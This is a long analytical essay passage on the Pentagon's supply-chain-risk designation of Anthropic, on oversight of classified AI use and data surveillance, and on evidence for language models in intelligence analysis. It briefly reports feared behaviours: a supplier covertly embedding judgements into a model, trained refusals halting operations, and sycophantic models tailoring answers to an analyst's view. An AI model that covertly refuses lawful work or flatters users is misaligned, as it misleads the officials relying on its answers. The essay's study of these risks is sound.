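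Hegseth had used two statutes to impose the label, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on March 26, but the appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The appeals court weighed a financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

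### Why two courts disagreed

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress wrote to deal with "an adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery.

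The government's lawyers then raised a different danger, that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and political judgements into a model before delivery. Lin replied that the department was free to buy from another company, but had shown no specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)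 by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic. On this reading, a supplier that openly trains a model to refuse some tasks can be a risk even if its intentions are good.

The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. This reasoning did not depend on a kill switch. Katsas had similarly remarked at the hearing in May that AI would be totally different three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority also held that Hegseth could choose a clean break rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

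This reasoning is technically sound, because a supplier can put limits into the next version that tests may not find. But the same is true of every company that sells a closed model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than the others. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. For a delivered model, this can only mean that it refuses a request because of its training. Testers can look for such refusals before an operation by giving the model the orders that officers expect to use, although they may miss a refusal that only an unusual order would trigger.

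Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress had deception in mind. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates pointed to a different kind of threat.

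The majority's definition could easily fit OpenAI. OpenAI keeps full discretion over a safety stack inside a classified network and updates its filters there, which gives it more control over a working model than Anthropic had. If that stack blocked an officer's request, it would "deny" the use of the product in the majority's sense. OpenAI is protected by its agreement to "all lawful purposes" and by the department's goodwill, which could change.

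The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny, but the two courts also disagreed about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin found that it acted because of the company's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because the company had refused a contract term. Michael's memorandum supports Lin, since it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The best evidence for the appeals court's view is that the ban came within days of the refusal, whereas Anthropic had been campaigning on AI safety for years.

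Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive, too few to support a confident forecast. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

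### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. The appeals court majority wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief listed on the government's side in the appeal, objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

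Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. The District Court saw this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say over operations. A commander with minutes to decide would still have good reason to reject such an arrangement, because the company's staff might be asleep or might lack the clearance to hear why the exception was necessary.

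Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Amodei told Michael that the company had based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave, including their unusual failures, and was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to sell its model for that purpose, even if the purpose is legal.

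The argument from reliability is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a fault in the product. But its main concern was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Congress should decide how to change that law, and a company has no special authority on the question, though it can refuse to take part in the surveillance, as any citizen can.

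Isolation also weakens the company's claim to know best how reliable the model is. Anthropic has test results and knows how it trained Claude, but it can't see how Claude performs on classified work. The department can see this but knows much less about how the model came to behave as it does. Limits based on reliability would be easier to defend if the company shared its evidence of failures and the department repeated the tests on classified material. The two could then agree on a test result that would lift each limit.

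The two sides are closer than the insults suggest. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and AFPI accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Their main disagreement starts when a model is already built into working systems and one side wants new terms. By then the department cannot leave quickly, and the supplier can ask for more than it could at the start. The department is partly responsible for this, since it had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and relied on a single company's models for its classified work.

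### How the NSA lost a model that nobody could switch off

In June 2026, White House limits cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5, Defense One reported. This is compatible with Anthropic's evidence that it cannot shut down a model in government hands, because that evidence concerned copies Anthropic had delivered to the department or its contractors.

An agency that uses a model hosted on someone else's computers depends on the operator for every answer. The operator can close the agency's account within minutes, by its own choice or on government orders. If the agency has its own copy, the weights sit on machines the supplier cannot reach, so the model keeps working even if the supplier objects. The most likely explanation for the NSA's loss of access is that the affected staff used a hosted version. A legal order could also have stopped them from using a copy that still worked, since an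 air gap does not exempt an agency from the law. In either case, the White House imposed the limits, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic would cut off a customer over its own principles.

An agency with a delivered copy still depends on its supplier for new versions, but losing the supplier affects it more slowly. If important new versions come out every three months, as Katsas's remark implies, the agency would be two versions behind after six months, the time that Hegseth allowed for replacing Claude. This may hardly matter for translating radio traffic, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in software, because an attacker may already have the newer model. An agency can reduce the risks of both losing access suddenly and falling behind by keeping an older delivered model running alongside the newest hosted one. If it loses the hosted model, its analysts can continue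 processing reports with the older one, though they will have more mistakes to check.

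## Who oversees the government's own use of the model?

Anthropic cannot see how officials use the models it delivers, and OpenAI's cleared staff see only what the government allows. The government's own lawyers, inspectors, legislators and judges are therefore mainly responsible for catching misuse on a classified network. They have powers that suppliers lack, but Congress designed most of those powers for decisions that a person had made and could explain.

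### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the difficulty a "double black box". The outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security work (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, *The Double Black Box*, 2025). The inner box is an AI system whose reasoning is hard to inspect, even for the people who use it. Deeks writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that overseers of secret work mostly want to know whether the government acted lawfully and effectively, who is accountable, and how officials justify their actions. Officials who don't fully understand how they reached a decision will struggle to answer these questions.

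Suppose a model drafts an intelligence assessment that says a merchant ship is carrying parts for a foreign submarine, but American sailors board the ship and find tractor parts. A senator who asks about the mistake will get a briefing from the agency and may never learn of the model's role. If the shipowner sues, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and the judge may have to dismiss the case without examining the assessment. An inspector general can obtain the assessment and the reports behind it. But if the inspector asks the model why it linked the ship to the submarine, the model will write a new explanation, which may not match how it produced the original answer.

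People are hard to inspect too, since an analyst may forget or hide the real reason for a judgement. Unlike with a person, an inspector can give a static model the same reports repeatedly, leave one out, and see whether the answer changes. This works only if the agency kept exactly what the model read and lets the inspector use it, so secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the model's complexity.

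### What each overseer can demand

Deeks relies on Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general, whistleblowers and others for oversight, and does not expect any one of them to solve the problem alone.

Agency lawyers usually see a new use of a model first. They can ask engineers how the system works and advise against using it. Their advice is usually secret, including their advice on language models. They also work for the people they advise. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, which may make their successors less willing to object.

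Inspectors general have the widest access to files. They can demand their agency's records, question its staff and take complaints from employees about classified programmes. The defense secretary may stop an investigation to protect national security, but must tell Congress why. The Pentagon's inspector general audited the department's protection of AI data in 2020, before language models ran on its classified networks. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal, but did not reinstate anyone.

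The House and Senate intelligence committees have a legal right to full and current information about intelligence activities, and Congress can withhold money from an agency that refuses to provide it. In practice, members depend on briefings. Most of their personal staff have no access to the relevant compartments, and the president can choose to tell only eight members about the most sensitive covert actions. Senator Warner's disputed account of the Mythos test suggests that a technical result can easily change between a general's briefing and a senator's speech.

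Other members of Congress often have to write letters. In June 2026 Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if a new policy on autonomous weapons shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

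The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps for intelligence purposes inside the United States and the rules for searching some foreign intelligence. Its judges meet in secret and usually hear only from the government, though they can appoint an outside lawyer to argue the other side. The court is not known to have ruled on the use of a language model. In an opinion released in 2023, the court described a pattern of more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of intercepted communications. Justice Department auditors could find such searches because the FBI had kept records of them. The court has no comparable role when an agency buys data.

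The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine counterterrorism programmes across the government and request classified records. Much of what the public knows about the telephone records and foreign surveillance programmes comes from its 2014 reports. The board held a public forum on AI in July 2024 but has apparently not reported on any agency's use of a language model. In January 2025 Trump removed three of its members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum.

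Checking whether a system works also depends on staff. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same summer, senators proposed making that office responsible for testing more AI systems.

### The rules, and what has replaced them

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. An accompanying framework listed forbidden uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right, or circulate intelligence analysis based only on a model's output without warning readers. The framework also required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for uses that could do serious harm.

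None of this is still in force, because Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The replacement directs agencies to adopt AI faster and requires systems that staff can monitor and correct. Agencies may not use AI to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", censor speech or embed ideological bias. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for meeting these obligations.

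The surveillance clause adds little, because it prohibits only surveillance that was already illegal. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum. When an agency head grants a waiver to keep a supplier that has repeatedly acted against the policy, the report goes to two White House aides, not to Congress.

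The memorandum may still lead to better safeguards. Trump gave officials until September 3 to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The policy should follow the civilian rules as far as appropriate, which require testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. Officials also had until October 3 to submit standard testing methods. But the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public may see only part of the result. It is unclear whether officials met either deadline.

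| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | What it requires | What officials can waive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 memorandum and framework | Trump rescinded both in June 2026 | Formerly, national security agencies | Bans on listed uses; tests and risk assessments for high-impact uses | Agencies could waive some safeguards for particular systems |
| NSPM-11 | In force since June 2026 | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies and others with a national security role | Faster adoption, controllable systems, lawful use, yearly policy reviews | Contract termination, for up to a year at a time; the memorandum has no waiver for the surveillance clause |
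| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 text, with an update due in September 2026 | The Defense Department | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force; senior review of certain weapons | Senior review, in urgent need, but not legal review |
| Intelligence Community Directive 505 | Dates from January 2025; the effect of NSPM-11 is unclear | Intelligence agencies | Defined responsibilities for governing AI | The director of national intelligence can amend it |
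| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Law since December 2025 | Mainly the Defense Department; the intelligence part binds the agencies | A steering committee on advanced AI; a standard way to assess models | Depends on the provision |
| Defence authorisation bill for 2027 | Not yet law | Nobody yet | Final terms depend on Congress | Not settled |

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not govern an analyst's summary, even if a commander relies on it to choose a target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. A House proposal would address part of the gap in coverage by requiring the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including in planning and target development (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress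 Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

The 2026 act provides more for evaluating models than for investigating how they were used. Its steering committee will develop policy on the risks of advanced AI, and its assessment framework covers models that the department already uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Neither gives an outside inspector a record of the specific answers an analyst received from a model.

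The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 came closer. As Liang describes it, the department would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But these provisions concerned autonomous weapons and military AI, and were less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The House version was sparser and left more to the Pentagon. Both chambers released texts on December 8, with differences still to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House text also contains the intelligence authorisation act for 2027, so one vote may settle the rules for both the military and the intelligence agencies.

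### Searching data the government already holds

Domestic surveillance is hard for these overseers to monitor because a model can reveal a great deal about Americans without any new wiretap. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, described the available data in a court brief, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), supporting Anthropic. The groups were arguing for one side, but they took much of their evidence from the government's own letters and memoranda.

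The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying smartphone location data for two and a half years. It kept the American locations in a separate database, which staff needed only internal approval to search. One military supplier collected locations through ordinary apps, including a weather app and a Muslim prayer app. The NSA and other parts of the Defense Department have bought records of internet traffic, which can show the websites a person visits.

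Suppose an analyst who follows a foreign navy suspects that somebody at an American shipyard is selling it plans. The agency has bought phone location data without names. The analyst asks a model which phones are at the yard on weekdays and have stopped near the foreign country's trade office. If 4,000 phones belong to yard workers and one in 200 stopped there last month, the model returns 20. It then finds the street where each phone is kept overnight and looks for a resident who lists the shipyard as an employer online. This gives the analyst up to 20 names. Probably at most one of these people is guilty, and the innocent could include a welder whose dentist is next door to the trade office.

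Investigators could always combine location trails, browsing records and social media posts by hand, but it might have taken a team several weeks, so they had a reason not to do it often. The ACLU and CDT argue that AI removes this practical limit because it can do the same work in moments. Congress never wrote the limit into law, so it can disappear without any official deciding to remove it.

Existing statutes mostly regulate how the government obtains information. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when an agency demands certain data from a communications provider, but ACLU and CDT point out that the act doesn't cover data brokers. The Defense Department holds that its data purchases also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A 2016 department manual allows staff to deliberately collect public information about Americans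 if they reasonably believe it necessary for one of the department's functions. The department counts information that anyone can buy as public.

The government replies that the law already limits what its staff may do. The Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the department's own rules apply to a search with a model just as they do to one with a spreadsheet. This is correct. A model can also sometimes protect privacy. In the shipyard case, it could show the analyst only 20 records, whereas a team working by hand might have looked through thousands.

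But much depends on who interprets the law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The justices worried that the government could cheaply compile a detailed history of almost anyone's movements. This reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a model that can connect those movements to a name. The Defense Intelligence Agency, however, regards *Carpenter* as a narrow decision that does not address buying data, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough.

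The government can also secretly interpret an ordinary word in a law very broadly. The ACLU and CDT note that for nearly a decade the NSA collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents. An official who sincerely promises to use a model lawfully may still rely on an interpretation that no outsider has tested.

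Rules about searching were also written with names and phone numbers in mind. In 2018 Congress required agencies to record every term identifying an American that they use to search communications collected under Section 702, a programme that targets foreigners abroad. An analyst who asks a model "Who has been helping the shipping agent?" types no such term, yet the answer may name Americans. Overseers would need agencies to record the people each search reveals as well as the words the analyst types.

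The government is right that the law still applies when analysts use a model, but the critics have the better argument about purchased data. The law in this area restricts how agencies acquire data much more than how they analyze it, and AI has mainly made analysis easier. Congress could require a court order before staff search purchased data for information about a particular American, with an exception for emergencies. Analysts would still be free to use a model on foreign radio traffic.

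### What to record about one answer

An overseer who wants to check a single answer needs the agency to have kept:

- the exact version of the model, with a checksum of its weights, and its settings
- the whole prompt, including instructions that software added and the analyst never saw
- each search the system ran, and each passage it retrieved, with the report's version and classification label at the time
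- any tools the model used and what they returned
- the complete answer, before anyone edited it
- who read the answer, which original reports they opened, what they changed, and what they decided

The last item is the hardest to capture, because a click on "approve" doesn't show that anyone thought about the answer. The rest mostly requires storage, which is cheap. If an agency's staff send 300,000 prompts a day and the text for each takes 40 kilobytes, the log grows by 12 gigabytes a day, or about 4.4 terabytes a year, which fits on one disk. Keeping four old versions of a trillion-weight model takes about another 4 terabytes.

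With these records, the inspector in the tractor case can repeat the original request, perhaps 200 times because answers vary from run to run. If the model reports submarine parts in 60 of the runs, the error is common and testers should have found it. If it never does, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, and the inspector should check whether the record is complete. The inspector can then remove one intercepted message at a time to find which one caused the error. This will not show why the message caused it, but it may be enough to assign responsibility and prevent a repeat.

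Intelligence officers have serious objections to such logs. A foreign service that obtained a complete log would learn what the agency worries about, which sources it trusts and which questions it cannot answer. The log would also put material from every compartment in one place. Analysts may also avoid awkward but useful questions if they expect an investigator to read them.

The objection is a good reason to avoid one large, widely readable log, but a weak reason to keep no records at all. Agencies already need to log prompts to catch insiders. They can store each record under the labels of the documents behind it, so an auditor needs the same access as the original reader. They can also give the inspector general a checksum of each day's log, which would expose any later change without disclosing the contents. A fixed deletion date, with exceptions for open investigations, would limit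 how much a thief could steal.

Auditors can check a random sample of prompts instead of reading them all. If 1% of a day's 300,000 prompts are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 30 of the 300,000 are improper, the chance falls to about 3%. Random checks can therefore detect misuse that is common across an agency, but will usually miss a single official who looks up a former spouse. To catch that official, auditors need to examine every search that returns information about an American, which requires a system that can recognise such searches.

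### Britain's judges and inspectors

Britain regulates the use of large datasets more directly. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency generally needs a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, meaning a collection of records that mostly concern people of no intelligence interest, even if the agency bought the data. A minister issues the warrant, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. The commissioner's office also inspects the agencies and has technical advisers. Someone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened, which American courts often don't allow.

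This system would probably have put the shipyard database before a judge, but not necessarily the analyst's question, because a warrant can permit many searches for the purposes it names. In 2024, Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, partly to help agencies develop machine learning. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee depends on the government for much of its access to information, as American committees do.

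Independent inspectors have not always found problems quickly. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled intercepted data unlawfully, and in 2023 the tribunal ruled that the failings went back to 2014. MI5 had known about some of the problems for years before it told the commissioner.

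## Does a language model improve intelligence analysis?

Experiments suggest that language models help analysts find facts faster, but there is much less evidence that they improve the judgements analysts draw from those facts. An agency can use a model lawfully and still reach a wrong conclusion, such as telling a minister that an army is going home when it is about to attack.

### What good analysis requires

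American agencies measure their reports against ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is better known as ICD 203. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress demanded such checks in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the failed estimate of Iraq's weapons. Four of the requirements matter most for language models:

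- Describe the sources behind a judgement, including their age, their access, their possible bias and the chance of deception.
- State how likely an event is and how good the evidence is, and explain what makes both uncertain.
- Separate what the sources reported from what the analyst assumes or concludes.
- Assess other plausible explanations, and name signs that would make them more or less likely.

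The directive defines words for likelihood as probability ranges. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Confidence instead describes the evidence behind a judgement. An analyst might think an attack unlikely but have low confidence in that view because the evidence comes from one fuel clerk.

The National Intelligence University found that the directive never defined levels of confidence, so agencies use them inconsistently. This makes it hard to test whether a model uses them correctly. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that a model's summaries meet the directive.

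### One question about a brigade

Suppose a foreign army's 4th Brigade has left its barracks and is moving towards the border. A minister asks whether it will attack within 30 days, and the analyst has 300 reports from the past two weeks.

A language model helps most with gathering evidence. It can translate intercepted messages, list every mention of a brigade with its time and place, and find a note about hospital beds that nobody thought to look for. It does harm if it misses a changed railway timetable because the timetable doesn't name the brigade.

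Next, the analyst puts the events in order. A message sent on Monday may describe a move planned for Friday, and an agency may file it on Sunday. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* (2025) warned that models struggled to draw conclusions from the timing of events. Current models are probably better at this, but a wrong date could still make a reaction to an exercise look like preparation for war.

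A model can easily make weak evidence look strong when it describes sources. It might shorten "a clerk who heard this from a driver" to "a source in the brigade". The American rules in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* direct analysts to take source descriptions from the original documents and to explain any substantial change.

A fluent summary can also make it hard to tell evidence from assumption. For example, the model might write that the brigade "moved its field hospital forward in preparation for an attack". A satellite photographed the hospital, but the model inferred that the brigade was preparing to attack.

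The model can quickly suggest alternative explanations, such as that the brigade is exercising, relieving another unit, or threatening the neighbour to win concessions. It can add that stocks of fresh blood would point towards an attack, because blood spoils and an army is less likely to move it for show. But a neat list may look like careful analysis even if nobody has tested any of the explanations against the reports. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that the models of that time summarised groups of documents well but were poor at speculative reasoning across them. Today's models reason much better. The paper also found that automatic scores comparing the wording of two reports were unusually high, even across different datasets, because intelligence reports share so much vocabulary. This still matters because a summary that names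 the wrong brigade could get a good score.

### Finding facts faster

In the most relevant experiment, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles and 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. About a third of the articles were unrelated to the attack. Fourteen soldiers, chosen at random, used deepCOM, a tool that answers questions from the articles with a language model, summarises them, and highlights names and places. The other fifteen used an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts had answered the same questions without a time limit, and the soldiers' answers were judged against theirs.

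The soldiers with deepCOM scored an average of over six and a half points higher on 21 questions worth one to three points each. They did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, such as which weapons the United States used in its retaliatory strike. On questions that required an argument, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts' overall.

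This is good evidence that the tool helps with facts under time pressure, but the sample was small and one of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The paper also suggests that AI could save time, but it bases this on an unfair comparison. The experts took 3 hours 49 minutes on average, while the soldiers took 30 minutes because they had to stop then, and many of them were running out of time on the later questions.

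*Revealing the True Indicators* (2025) measured speed more directly, in a study of junior cyber-threat analysts who picked out signs of an attack, such as malicious web addresses, from written reports. The analysts spent 43% less time per report and were more accurate when they could see labels and reasons suggested by LANCE, a tool that uses a language model. The researchers compared two stages of the same labelling project, so practice may explain some of the time saved.

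Models also let an agency cover more material. In a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, a Silicon Valley firm used AI to search unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The search found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce than human analysts had, according to Fortune (2024). The longer list is useful only if the additional names belong on it, and activity can be called suspicious on little evidence.

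Estimates of the total benefit are rougher. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute for British intelligence, cites a 2019 Deloitte estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. Translation probably accounts for some of the largest savings, because a model can give an analyst a rough translation of every intercept, while a linguist has time for only a few. The German trial included articles from Russian, Arabic and Persian news sites, but it did not measure translation separately.

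### Forecasting public events and secret ones

Judging whether the brigade will attack means forecasting, and models have become much better at that. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

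Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where professionals and bots forecast the same season's questions.

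The tie may still overstate how well an isolated model would forecast an attack. Contest questions tend to be about events such as a carmaker's quarterly deliveries. Thousands of people write about the company, the question defines exactly what counts, and the carmaker isn't trying to mislead forecasters. The analyst may have only four useful reports on the brigade, and its commander may have wanted the agency to collect some of them. Forecasting bots can also usually search the latest news, while an isolated model depends on what staff bring onto its network.

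An agency may also never learn whether it was right. If it warns of an attack and the government sends troops to the border, the enemy may call the attack off. The warning then looks like a false alarm even if it prevented a war.

Many secret questions have clear answers, such as whether a ship sails by Friday. An agency could record the model's probability p for each event, then mark the outcome x as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of (p − x)², and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. With a few hundred such questions, the agency could compare its isolated model's score with its analysts' scores.

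### Errors in a fluent answer

Models sometimes invent facts or attach real ones to the wrong source. Even a low rate of misattribution affects many reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on these tools, describes one system whose citations were 96% accurate. At that rate, reports with 25 citations would contain an average of one bad citation each, and if the errors are independent, 64% of the reports would contain at least one.

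A summary may also add information that isn't in the document. When Nitzl and colleagues tried other settings for deepCOM, the summaries generally worked well but included too much knowledge from the model's training. In a summary of a secret report, an old fact from a public website could look like new intelligence.

Omissions are harder to notice. DeepCOM shortens each text to between a third and a half of its length, mainly by cutting parts of sentences. Dropping a phrase such as "if the bridge is repaired in time" can turn a conditional plan into a firm one. The trial scored the soldiers' answers but did not count how often the cuts removed something important. If a model lost an important detail in 3% of reports, nine of the brigade analyst's 300 summaries would be missing one, and a reader could not tell which nine from the summaries alone.

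Many models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. An analyst who asks "What shows that the brigade is only exercising?" may get a persuasive case for an exercise. The German trial tested something similar with two trick questions. The first was which other nations took part in the American air strike, when none had. The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, when the articles contained none. DeepCOM's search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. Two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models are probably better at rejecting a false premise. An agency can measure sycophancy in its own model by asking a hundred questions neutrally, asking them again with the analyst's opinion included, and counting how many answers change.

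A model's confidence may not match its accuracy. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90% to each of a hundred statements and only 70 are true. An analyst who copied its figures would write "very likely" where the directive's scale calls for "likely". Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) say it is still unclear how analysts use a model's statements of uncertainty or how these affect their trust. A model that hedged every answer would not solve this, because under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

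These faults matter more as the work becomes harder. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) covers three stages of a cyber-threat analyst's work: sorting articles, searching for more information and drafting a report. According to the survey, a test of these stages found that models could produce structured drafts, but no model wrote a report that analysts would accept when the task was to work out who was behind a complex attack. The minister's question about the brigade is more like that task than like a search for web addresses.

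### Five reports from one clerk

Intelligence reports often repeat one another. For example, a fuel clerk might tell one agency that a brigade has received extra fuel. If an ally passes on the same claim, and two newspapers and a weekly review pick it up, the analyst has five reports from a single source. This problem is called circular reporting.

Suppose the chance of an attack was 10% before any report arrived, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of extra fuel is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three for each independent report:

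one report: 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%
five independent reports: 1/9 × 3⁵ = 27, a probability of about 96%

The attack is "unlikely" on the directive's scale in the first case and "almost certain" in the second. If all five reports come from the clerk, the correct probability is still 25%.

Search by meaning makes it easier to mistake repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation, because five versions of the same claim are similar and tend to come up together. A model can also help prevent this mistake by comparing dates and wording across 300 reports to find those with a common origin. But if the source's identity is in a compartment closed to the analyst, neither the analyst nor the model can tell that two reports come from the same person.

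The model's own writing can add to the repetition. If software saves the model's summary among the agency's reports, the next search may return it as a sixth piece of evidence. Agencies should label machine-written text and exclude it from searches for evidence. Hughes and colleagues at the Turing Institute also warn that a biased model can influence what an agency collects. If the model flags the 4th Brigade, the agency may send more satellites over it and get more photographs, which make the brigade look busier than its neighbours.

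An adversary can create false agreement on purpose. An army can announce an exercise, publish photographs of soldiers boarding trains home and order its radio operators to discuss leave. Every document is then genuine but misleading. Robert Dover, who has written on language models in intelligence, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries. In the case that the German soldiers studied, the Syrian, Russian and Iranian governments claimed that a bomb had hit an insurgent store of poison gas, while Western governments said that Syria's air force had dropped the gas. Counting the articles that supported each version would mostly measure how much each side published.

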